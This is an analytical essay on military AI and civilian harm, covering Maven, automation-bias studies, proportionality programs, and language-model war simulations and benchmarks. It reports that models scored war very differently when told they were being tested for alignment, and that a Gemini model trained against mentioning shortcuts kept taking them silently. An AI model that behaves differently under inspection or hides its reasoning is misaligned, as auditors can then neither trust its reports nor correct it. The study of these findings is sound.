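Supporters of military AI argue that it protects civilians by helping forces see more and make fewer mistakes. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The system combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one screen. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system helped to choose weapons as well as targets in that war. Its help with choosing weapons could reduce civilian harm if it led planners to use smaller bombs.

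Software could also prevent errors people make under stress. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the correct identification from the ship's combat system.

These are good reasons to think that AI could reduce harm, but they aren't evidence that it has. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking to field tools specifically to protect civilians. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and that the fault is in how it selects targets.

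AI's effect on civilian harm is hard to measure because the public seldom knows which strikes used AI. In February 2024, the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted responsibility for a civilian death. When Airwars asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the officer had described. If the military does not record which strikes use AI, it cannot compare casualty rates for strikes with and without it.

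#### The Somalia study

A study by Shabibi, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Somalia was an important early test because Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

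| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from the higher death rate per strike. With so few strikes, chance alone could explain the rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five.

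Any of several other changes at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let less senior commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

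Shabibi acknowledges these other causes, and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions almost impossible. He does conclude that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but the figures can't show that it didn't, because even more people might have died under the looser rules without Maven. A stronger study would compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven wasn't used.

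The increase in strikes may be the most important result, since Maven is partly meant to find more targets faster. A vice admiral who oversaw the programme said that 20 people using Maven and Palantir's system had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. If software halves the deaths per strike but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by half.

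Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the speed at which AI finds targets threatens restraint. The law does not require forces to attack every lawful target, and they have often spared some because they lacked the time or staff to attack them all. A human team might find a hundred targets in a year, whereas an AI system might produce fifty in a day. Even if each strike were lawful and its expected harm carefully estimated, the total destruction could be far greater than before. Shereshevsky concedes that a government determined to cause widespread destruction might manage it without AI.

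### How people treat a machine's estimate

A better estimate saves lives only if the commander uses it well. Many lawyers and ethicists worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. Participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from a decision-support system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

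This is good evidence that people won't approve whatever a computer recommends. But they may be slower to approve without being better at spotting errors. If the machine's estimate is as reliable as the officer's, there is no reason to treat the two differently. And if extra detail makes people trust the machine more, it may do so even when the detail is wrong.

Two experiments tested how military cadets respond to wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared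 with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

Those percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the source's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been thoroughly tested. Training may explain their advantage, but so may greater familiarity with AI, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

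Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include people who had nothing to change, since their first answer already matched the advice.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some videos carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why they relied on their own eyes.

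The cadets in both experiments could check the machine by looking at the wing or at the object in the stranger's hand. An officer who receives an estimate of two people in a house usually cannot see inside, and so has much less reason to disagree. These results are therefore reassuring about labels on a video, but less so about estimates of how many people are indoors.

Evidence that people over-rely on AI under time pressure comes mostly from accounts of real operations. Airwars reports that an Israeli intelligence source spent about 20 seconds checking each target from Lavender, a program that scores Gaza's residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The source described having "zero added-value as a human". Human Rights Watch warns that pressure to produce many targets quickly encourages this kind of reliance.

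Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hurried checks were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main problem was a policy of accepting uncertain targets, and training officers to resist automation bias would not have solved it. Both explanations can be true, since commanders who demand hundreds of targets a day leave their staff little time to question any of them.

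A reliable program may be harder to supervise than an erratic one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen fifty good occupancy estimates may be less likely to question the fifty-first, even if it is for a school full of displaced families.

None of the three experiments isolated the effect of time pressure, so they don't contradict the accounts from Gaza. A more relevant test would give experienced officers occupancy estimates for buildings they cannot see into, some of them badly wrong. Half the officers would have ten minutes for each strike and half would have 20 seconds. Some officers in each group would also see the age of the census, the number of phones that had gone silent and the chance that the building was crowded. If those officers caught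 more of the errors even in 20 seconds, designers would know to put that information on the screen. If only the officers with ten minutes caught the errors, commanders would have to approve fewer strikes per hour.

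## Programs and language models that judge proportionality

Even with a better casualty estimate, the commander must decide whether the harm would be excessive. Some researchers have built programs that make this judgment too, returning a verdict such as "proportional" or "disproportional". Older programs apply rules written by their designers, while language models can respond to an ordinary written description of a strike. Both can return a verdict in seconds, but it is much harder to determine whether the verdict is sound.

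### The ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his Georgia Institute of Technology colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described an "ethical governor" for armed robots. The software would check each proposed attack before the robot could fire, much as a governor keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin hoped that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself.

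The governor's constraints were prohibitions from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, and obligations from the rules of engagement and the mission's orders. The robot could fire only if an obligation required the attack and no prohibition ruled it out, so it held fire by default.

If an attack passed those checks, the software assessed its proportionality. Much like an analyst at the middle levels of the American method, it searched the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that would probably destroy the target with little collateral damage. How much damage the governor would accept depended on the target's level of "military necessity".

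People had to supply that level to the governor, so they made the hardest value judgment before the search began. If an officer rated a minor target as highly necessary, the software would permit more damage than it should, even if it worked correctly.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces watched Taliban fighters gather for a funeral in a cemetery and did not fire. The governor also held fire, because its rules protected the cemetery. In another scenario, it allowed an attack after finding a way to limit the damage. The software followed its rules in these scenarios, which its designers had built, but the demonstrations did not test whether a real drone could recognise a cemetery or whether military lawyers would accept the levels of necessity.

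### Programs that learn a table of answers

More recent programs learn their verdicts, but from rules that people have already written. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands presented several of them at ICCWS, a cyber warfare conference, in 2026. Maathuis describes the simplest to follow in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. The program reduces a strike to four ratings: civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage (each low, medium or high), and damage to civilian objects (yes or no). It classifies each of the 54 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 2) as "proportional" or "disproportional".

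Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The program keeps a score for both answers in every situation, and all the scores start at zero. At each step it receives a random situation. It usually gives the answer with the higher score, but 10% of the time it explores by answering at random. The reward is +10 if the answer matches an expert rule and −10 if it doesn't. The program then updates the score of the answer it gave:

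new score = old score + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × best score in the next situation − old score)

The first matching answer raises its score from 0 to 1 (0.1 × 10), and a first wrong answer lowers its score to −1. After enough repetition, the matching answer has the higher score in every situation. The next situation is random, so the part of the formula about it doesn't help the program tell a right verdict from a wrong one. That part is useful in games like chess, where one move affects the next position.

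After 1,000 rounds of training, the program matched all 54 rules, classifying 34 situations as proportional and 20 as disproportional. But Maathuis tested it on the same 54 situations it had trained on, so the result does not show how well it would classify new ones.

In a second version, the injury rating includes psychological harm. Maathuis made the program learn more slowly and explore more. It again matched every rule, but judged 22 situations disproportional instead of 20. The two extra verdicts came from the new answer key. A commander could use this comparison to see how often a wider definition of harm would change a decision, but the comparison is not evidence that psychological harm should count.

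Maathuis tried other ways of learning the same kind of table. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* compares two more kinds of reinforcement learning. The program in *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* starts with 50 to 100 random answer sheets, combines the ones that match the most rules, and occasionally flips an answer at random.

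| Method | Match with the rules, physical harm only | Match with psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| PPO | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| Genetic algorithm | 54 of 54 | 52 of 54 |
| SARSA | About 44% | About 41% |
| Always answering "proportional" (Q-learning rules) | 34 of 54 (63%) | 32 of 54 (59%) |

SARSA did worse than a program that approved everything would have done. Maathuis also reports that it earned high positive rewards during training, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of only 44%, because a program with that accuracy should lose more points than it gains. Maathuis acknowledges that the perfect scores may reflect overfitting, in which a program learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones.

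### Who wrote the answers

The rules in these programs come from earlier work by Maathuis and colleagues. None of the tests compared the programs' verdicts with new judgments from lawyers or commanders.

The program's accuracy measures how well it matches the designers' rule, so a program trained on a bad rule can score as well as one trained on a good rule. If the rule said that a high number of deaths is proportional even when the military advantage is low, the program would earn +10 for agreeing, would soon agree every time, and would still be 100% accurate. To test the rule itself, researchers would need judgments from people who had no part in writing it, but even experts disagree widely about how much harm is acceptable.

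A reviewer could find some bad rules without asking an expert by testing whether more harm, with everything else the same, ever changes the verdict from disproportional to proportional. It never should. The table has only 54 situations, so one person could check all of it in an afternoon. But a table that approves every strike would also pass this test.

The program also leaves much of the difficulty to the person who assigns the ratings, since it only looks up the answer once they are set. That person has to decide whether four deaths are "low" or "medium", and how much military advantage a strike offers. In the example of the two warehouses, they would have to rate the advantage as high for the rockets that are ready to fire and low for the others.

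Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried something more elaborate. They simulated an officer and an AI system assessing a cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. The simulation tracks the officer's expertise and workload, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the officer's trust in the AI, and the authority that the AI has. For example:

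change in the AI's authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The result is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI's authority rises at first. Later, trust collapses and the AI loses authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the simulated hour, which Maathuis and Cools treat as a reason to delay, change or abandon the attack.

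They chose the weights, the starting values and the scenario themselves, and did not compare the result with a real case or a legal opinion. Their decision to make the military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has is particularly hard to defend. In the simulation, the advantage falls when the officer stops trusting the software, even though the air defences are as important as before. Delegating work might speed up an attack, but a commander shouldn't be able to make it look more proportionate by handing more of the decision to a machine.

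In *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) propose a rule that requires planners of attacks on enemy AI systems to take steps to reduce severe harm when it is at least 75% likely. They call the rule "fully auditable" because a reviewer can trace which ratings triggered it. That is useful, but the trace does not explain why the threshold is 75%. A 70% chance of severe harm would not trigger the rule, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions at either probability.

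### Language models in simulated wars

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read about the warehouse, the neighbours and the rockets in ordinary prose, without anyone first reducing the strike to four ratings. But nobody has written down an answer for each situation, so the only way to find out how the model will respond is to test it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulations of an air war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. On each of 14 turns, it chose up to three actions per country from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played the same crisis ten times in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle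 East.

Two of Drinkall's measures count strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. The other two use a casualty figure for each of those targets, which was inspired by the American casualty limit and is an average from three historical attacks. The figure is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. One measure averages the figures for the strikes each model chose, and the other averages the highest figure from each simulation.

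| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama's average casualty figure was 28.4 and Gemini's was 17.6. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that chose fairly restrained strikes early in a war could choose much more harmful ones later. How often the models struck civilian targets varied little by region.

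Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions, so Llama's strikes on civilian targets made up only about 1.4% of that maximum. That rate is still far too high for a planning tool, because an officer who received a few hundred suggestions could expect several to be plainly unlawful.

Drinkall warns that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half of the options were strikes. No human officers played the same simulations, so we can't tell whether they would have done better. The test is also a better measure of whether models aim at lawful targets than of whether they judge proportionality well. A strike on an airbase counts as causing no civilian casualties, even if there are homes next to the base. A strike on a railway station counts as causing 30, whether it stops an invasion or achieves nothing.

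These models did much better when someone asked them directly to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 unlawful requests, including some for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. Yet GPT-4o chose to strike a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. A blatantly unlawful request is probably easier to recognise than an unlawful option in a long list during a simulated war.

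### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models do well on tests of the rules, but applying the rules to a messy situation is harder. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested mostly older models on American military doctrine, and the best systems already scored above 93% in most categories, although they did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and asked them to propose a plan of action. It measured how often the plans complied with the legal constraints in each scenario, such as those concerning human shields, protected buildings or the risk of disproportionate harm. The tests took place in January and February 2026.

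| Model | Compliance, standard mode | Compliance when reasoning first | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model | 31.0% | Not available | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The leading models mostly erred in borderline cases, while the small ones often approved direct attacks on hospitals or civilian areas. Small models matter because armed forces may want software that runs offline on a laptop. Compressing Llama 3.2 to make it faster cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

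Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgment. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, even though the violence and legal problems were similar.

When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the sentences from a scenario, the tactical quality of Claude's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced 40% of the information with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other rather than become more cautious. This is worrying for real targeting because reports can conflict, as the files on the Mosul strike did about whether anyone had warned of civilians.

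Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can now do. But Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that the American military has adopted language models far faster than anyone can test them for real conditions.

### Agreement with experts

Li and colleagues used language models both to write the plans and to grade them. The three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, so a model sometimes graded its own plans. To limit this problem, three experts in military law wrote checklists for the graders to follow, and a majority of the graders decided whether each plan was lawful.

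The researchers then compared five models' grades with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, the models agreed with the experts 89% of the time on average. When the models had to rely on their own legal judgment, agreement fell to 71%.

The overall figures combine two kinds of error: missing a violation, which is more serious, and condemning a lawful plan. The reported percentages imply that the experts found 13 of the 27 plans lawful and 14 unlawful. On average, the models missed about five of the 14 violations (37%) without a checklist and about two (16%) with one. They also wrongly condemned 20% of the lawful plans without a checklist and 6% with one.

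In a sample of 27, a single case changes a model's score by almost four percentage points, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But all five models improved substantially with a checklist. The experts had already done much of the difficult work by turning proportionality into a list of things to check, and a different panel might have written a different list. The results therefore suggest that a model can apply one panel's standard fairly well, not that it has found the right standard.

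### Whether the verdict stays the same

A commander who asks about the same strike twice should get the same verdict. Language models don't guarantee this, because they normally choose their words partly at random. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five models tested gave answers that differed in substance, not just in wording, when given the same crisis more than once. Newer models may be more consistent, and engineers can reduce the randomness, but even a model that always gives the same answer to one description may give a different one when the same facts are described differently.

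A small change to the prompt can have a large effect even on recent models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each of which was either low or high. Every model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the beginning.

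With that sentence, the average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12.

When the models thought someone was testing them, their scores were lower overall. After Chupilkin allowed for this, the weight on civilian victims had hardly changed on average. The main difference was that the models gave less weight to success and domestic support.

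Deciding to start a war is different from judging one strike, and the extra sentence gave the models new information rather than just rewording the old. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit a machine's verdicts. If a model weighs harm and advantage differently during an inspection than during a war, the inspector has not tested how it makes wartime judgments.

Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues tested whether the verdict on a strike changes when the same facts are worded differently. Researchers could easily test this by writing the warehouse case in a hundred ways, changing the order of the facts or calling the neighbours "four civilians" in one version and "a couple and their two children" in another. If a model approved the strike in 80 versions and rejected it in 20, a reviewer would know that the wording had affected the verdict, without having to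 know which verdict was right.

### Whether a model's reasons explain its verdict

Unlike a table of 54 answers, language models can also write out their reasons, and doing so seems to help. In the WARBENCH tests, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when models reasoned before answering, and Li and colleagues noticed that the models more often mentioned legal constraints, such as whether a building was protected.

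This is evidence that reasoning can improve a verdict, but not that the written reasons are complete or true. A model could write a careful paragraph about civilians and still approve a strike mainly because someone had described the target as important. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out the cues that had changed their answers.

Training can make this worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, which the figures do not show. Google gives this as an example of why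 it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

An armed force could easily make the same mistake on purpose by training a targeting model with a penalty for any reasoning that mentions a doubtful motive, such as revenge or the wish to meet a quota. The model might stop acting on such motives, or it might only stop writing about them. The files would look the same in both cases, and lawyers would lose a warning sign.

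Chupilkin's method, changing one fact to see whether the answer changes, is a better way to find out what drives a verdict. If a model writes that it rejected the warehouse strike because of the apartment building, a reviewer can remove the building from the description and ask again. If the model still rejects the strike, the building was probably not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one. This tests the model's explanation, though it doesn't reveal everything that happens inside the model.

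### The case for machine verdicts and the duty of commanders

The best argument for machine verdicts is that programs are easier to test than people. A general who has approved a strike can't forget the decision and make it again with one fact changed, but a program can judge a thousand variations overnight. A reviewer can then check whether more harm ever makes the program more likely to approve an attack. The program also doesn't get tired or want revenge for a friend's death. If an armed force finds a fault, it can correct every copy at once and repeat the same tests.

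No program yet combines these advantages with good judgment. A table of 54 answers is consistent, but it can't account for the residents who might leave at noon. A language model can, but its verdict may depend on how someone describes them. Consistency is also a drawback when the standard is wrong, because every copy of a program will make the same mistake, while commanders with different standards will make different ones.

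Lawyers also object that the legal duties in an attack fall on people, an objection that would apply even to a very accurate program. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Drinkall quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who says that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". On this view, if an officer follows a language model's recommendation to bomb a hospital, the officer may have broken the law, but the model has not, because the law does not apply to it.

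Arkin's design included a "responsibility advisor", which would require the people in charge to accept responsibility explicitly before they used the robot. But an officer could accept responsibility and then approve whatever the system recommended, without making their own judgment.

A commander who lets a program decide how many deaths would be excessive has delegated the judgment itself, not just a fact needed to make it. A defender of machine verdicts could reply that commanders already rely on calculations they don't make themselves, such as the hazard radii in the American tables. But engineers can check a radius by exploding a bomb on a test range, and no such test can show whether a number of deaths is excessive.

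The objection doesn't rule out using a program to advise, especially one that can flag a strike as unlawful but never approve it. Suppose planners propose 1,000 strikes, 50 of which legal experts would consider unlawful. At the error rates in the WARBENCH comparison, a model without a checklist would catch about 31 of the 50 and raise 190 false alarms. With a checklist, it would catch about 42 and raise 59 false alarms. Rechecking 59 lawful strikes seems worthwhile to stop 42 unlawful ones. The commander would still have to judge the strikes the model didn't flag, because about eight of them would be unlawful.

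## What an auditable proportionality judgment requires

A lawyer or program checking a strike depends on the file that planners leave behind. The planners of the Mosul strike made no casualty estimate, and the estimate for Minab is still secret. An outsider could check a proportionality judgment if six things existed: a record sealed before the strike, a probability for each possible outcome, an independent count of the casualties, routine scoring of the estimates, reasons that people can compare across cases, and an auditor with access to secrets and the power to act. Targeting staff could produce the record and the probabilities, but they should not be the only people who count the casualties or decide who may read the file.

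### A record sealed before the strike

The proportionality rule depends on what the commander expected, and people remember their expectations differently once they know the result. Planners therefore need to finish the record before the attack, in a form that nobody can secretly edit afterwards.

Sealing a file is technically easy. A hash function is a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a digest. Changing even one digit in the file, such as in the number of residents, produces a completely different digest. The command could send the digest to an outside body before the strike and keep the file itself. Years later, an auditor could run the file through the same function and check whether the digests match. The outside body would learn nothing about the strike in the meantime, provided the file also contained random text to stop anyone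 from guessing its contents and testing the guess against the digest.

For the warehouse strike, the record might look like this (all the details are invented).

| Entry | Example | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with dates and sources | Image of the apartment building, 12 days old; count of residents from a survey two years ago | Look for old or false information |
| Software, with its version and approved use | Estimation tool, version 4.2, approved for fixed targets | Repeat the calculation on the same version |
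| Casualty estimate | Chance of each outcome | Compare it with what happened |
| Anticipated advantage, in words | Destroys about 60 rockets that a crew could fire tonight | Find out whether the rockets were there |
| Alternatives rejected | A smaller bomb would not get through the roof; by noon the rockets would be gone | Check whether the attacker took feasible precautions |
| Approver | Named officer, 21:40 | Check the officer's authority and how long they had to decide |

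The software version matters because a model can change after an armed force starts using it. An auditor who tested this year's version might find no fault, even though last year's version had produced a bad estimate. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, also point out that a model's purpose can change. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting.

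The stated military advantage needs to be specific enough that later intelligence could contradict it, as in "a crew could fire these rockets tonight." "Degrades the enemy's capability" is too vague because it fits almost any outcome.

Much of this information should already be in the electronic target folder, and software could add the dates, versions and times. An officer might need a few minutes to explain why the alternatives would not work. The seal should also cover every earlier version of the estimate.

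A seal proves that nobody has altered the file, but not that its contents are true. The target record for the school in Minab would have passed a seal check, because the false label was already in the record before the strike.

### A probability for each outcome

An auditor cannot tell from an estimate of four casualties how surprising nine would be. A range of outcomes with a probability for each, like the one for the night strike near the house and the apartment block, would solve this.

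American analysts would have to state the chance of killing a civilian for strikes rated low as well. A low rating might then mean a stated chance of 5%. Without such figures, an audit would cover only the strikes that planners already considered dangerous.

The probabilities should also allow for a mistake about the target. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the warehouse is a workshop with 30 people inside. That adds 0.9 to the expected casualties (0.03 × 30), and the commander also learns that there is a small chance of a disaster. In Kabul, that kind of mistake mattered more than anything in the weapon tables. A planner's 3% may be far too low, but an auditor can discover this only if the planner wrote it down.

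Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces may treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". This is a good reason to use percentages only for predictions and leave the proportionality judgment to the commander. It is a weaker reason to go back to a single number, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.

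Weapons engineers could estimate the chance of a miss fairly well, because they can test bombs. The chance that displaced families have moved into a building is much harder to estimate, and analysts would probably do it badly at first. They could improve once they began to see how accurate their estimates had been.

### Outcomes from outside the force

The force that carried out a strike has the best record of where and when it attacked, but it has a reason to find few civilian deaths. Monitoring groups, United Nations missions and local hospitals are better placed to count the deaths. To match deaths with strikes, they would need the force to release the time and coordinates of every strike, after a delay if necessary. They should also investigate a random sample of strikes that nobody has complained about.

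Two incomplete lists of strikes can help estimate how many both missed. Suppose the military records 10 strikes that killed civilians, local monitors record 12, and 6 strikes appear on both lists. The monitors found 6 of the military's 10, so they seem to find about 60% of deadly strikes, and the true total is probably about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). About 4 of those 20 are on neither list.

The calculation works only if the two lists are independent. In Yemen, Airwars had referred all three accepted attacks to the military, so the same calculation would wrongly suggest that Airwars had missed nothing.

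When investigators disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter, they should list him as disputed so the auditor can calculate the results both ways. If counting the disputed cases differently changes the verdict on the estimates, the auditor should report that too.

### Scoring the estimates

Suppose planners give each of 200 strikes a 5% chance of killing at least one civilian. If they are right, about ten of the strikes will do so (200 × 0.05). The exact number will vary by luck, and statisticians measure the usual size of that variation with the standard deviation:

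√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

The number of deadly strikes should fall between 7 and 13 about three quarters of the time. If investigators find 20, which is more than three standard deviations above the prediction, the estimates are almost certainly too low.

| Strikes | Deadly strikes predicted | Deadly strikes counted | Chance of counting at least that many if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|
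| 20 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 200, with half the deadly strikes never recorded | 10 | 10 | 55% |

Two deadly strikes in 20 is the same rate as 20 in 200, but it is almost no evidence that the estimates were wrong, because even with accurate estimates, at least two strikes in 20 would be deadly about a quarter of the time. Many commanders will never approve enough strikes for a personal score to be meaningful, so it makes more sense to score a method, a software version or a type of target.

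In the last row, 20 strikes killed civilians but investigators recorded only 10 of them. Because the recorded count matches the prediction exactly, bad estimates look perfect. A force that hardly investigates could earn an excellent score this way, so an auditor should always publish the score with an estimate of how many strikes with civilian deaths the investigators missed.

The standard deviation of 3.1 also assumes that the strikes are independent. If planners used one outdated census for a whole district, their estimates for that district will tend to be wrong together. Suppose the 200 strikes fall into ten districts of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between strikes in the same district. The standard deviation rises to about 5.2, and 20 deadly strikes are then less than two standard deviations above the prediction. The auditor would still suspect the estimates, but would want to check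 each district before blaming the whole method.

To be useful, estimates must be well calibrated and also distinguish riskier strikes from safer ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 strikes killed civilians. One analyst had given every strike a 10% chance of doing so. A second had given 40 strikes a 40% chance and the other 160 a 2.5% chance. Civilians were killed in 16 of the 40 and four of the 160. Both analysts were perfectly calibrated, but only the second showed the commander which strikes were more likely to kill civilians.

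The Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts and other predictions, captures this difference. For each strike, the auditor counts the outcome as 1 if a civilian died and 0 if not, subtracts the stated probability, and squares the result. The score is the average over all strikes, and lower is better. The first analyst scores 0.09 and the second 0.0675.

An auditor can score predictions of military advantage in the same way. None of the fifty American air strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 killed the intended person. If each had even a 10% chance of success, the chance of all fifty failing would be about 0.5% (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Planners who had written down their predictions might have noticed the problem long before the fiftieth strike.

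### Reasons that can be compared

Scoring can test predictions but not whether the commander was right to accept the harm. Testing that requires the commander to give reasons that someone else can compare with the reasons for another strike. Burridge's advice on Basra, that the casualties "would not be excessive", could be said of any strike an officer wanted to approve.

On a short form, the commander could state what the enemy will no longer be able to do and for how long, which earlier strike this one most resembles, and what would have made the commander refuse. For the warehouse, a commander might write, "I would have refused if we expected more than ten casualties, or if the enemy could not fire the rockets this week." If the same commander approved a strike a month later on rockets that had no launchers, with 15 expected casualties, the auditor could ask what had changed.

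Naming a refusal point for one strike need not set a general exchange rate between lives and rockets. In *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), written with Luke Moffett, Jessica Dorsey repeats her objection to quantifying the proportionality judgment. But the commander is still judging that strike in its context, and can name a different point tomorrow with an explanation.

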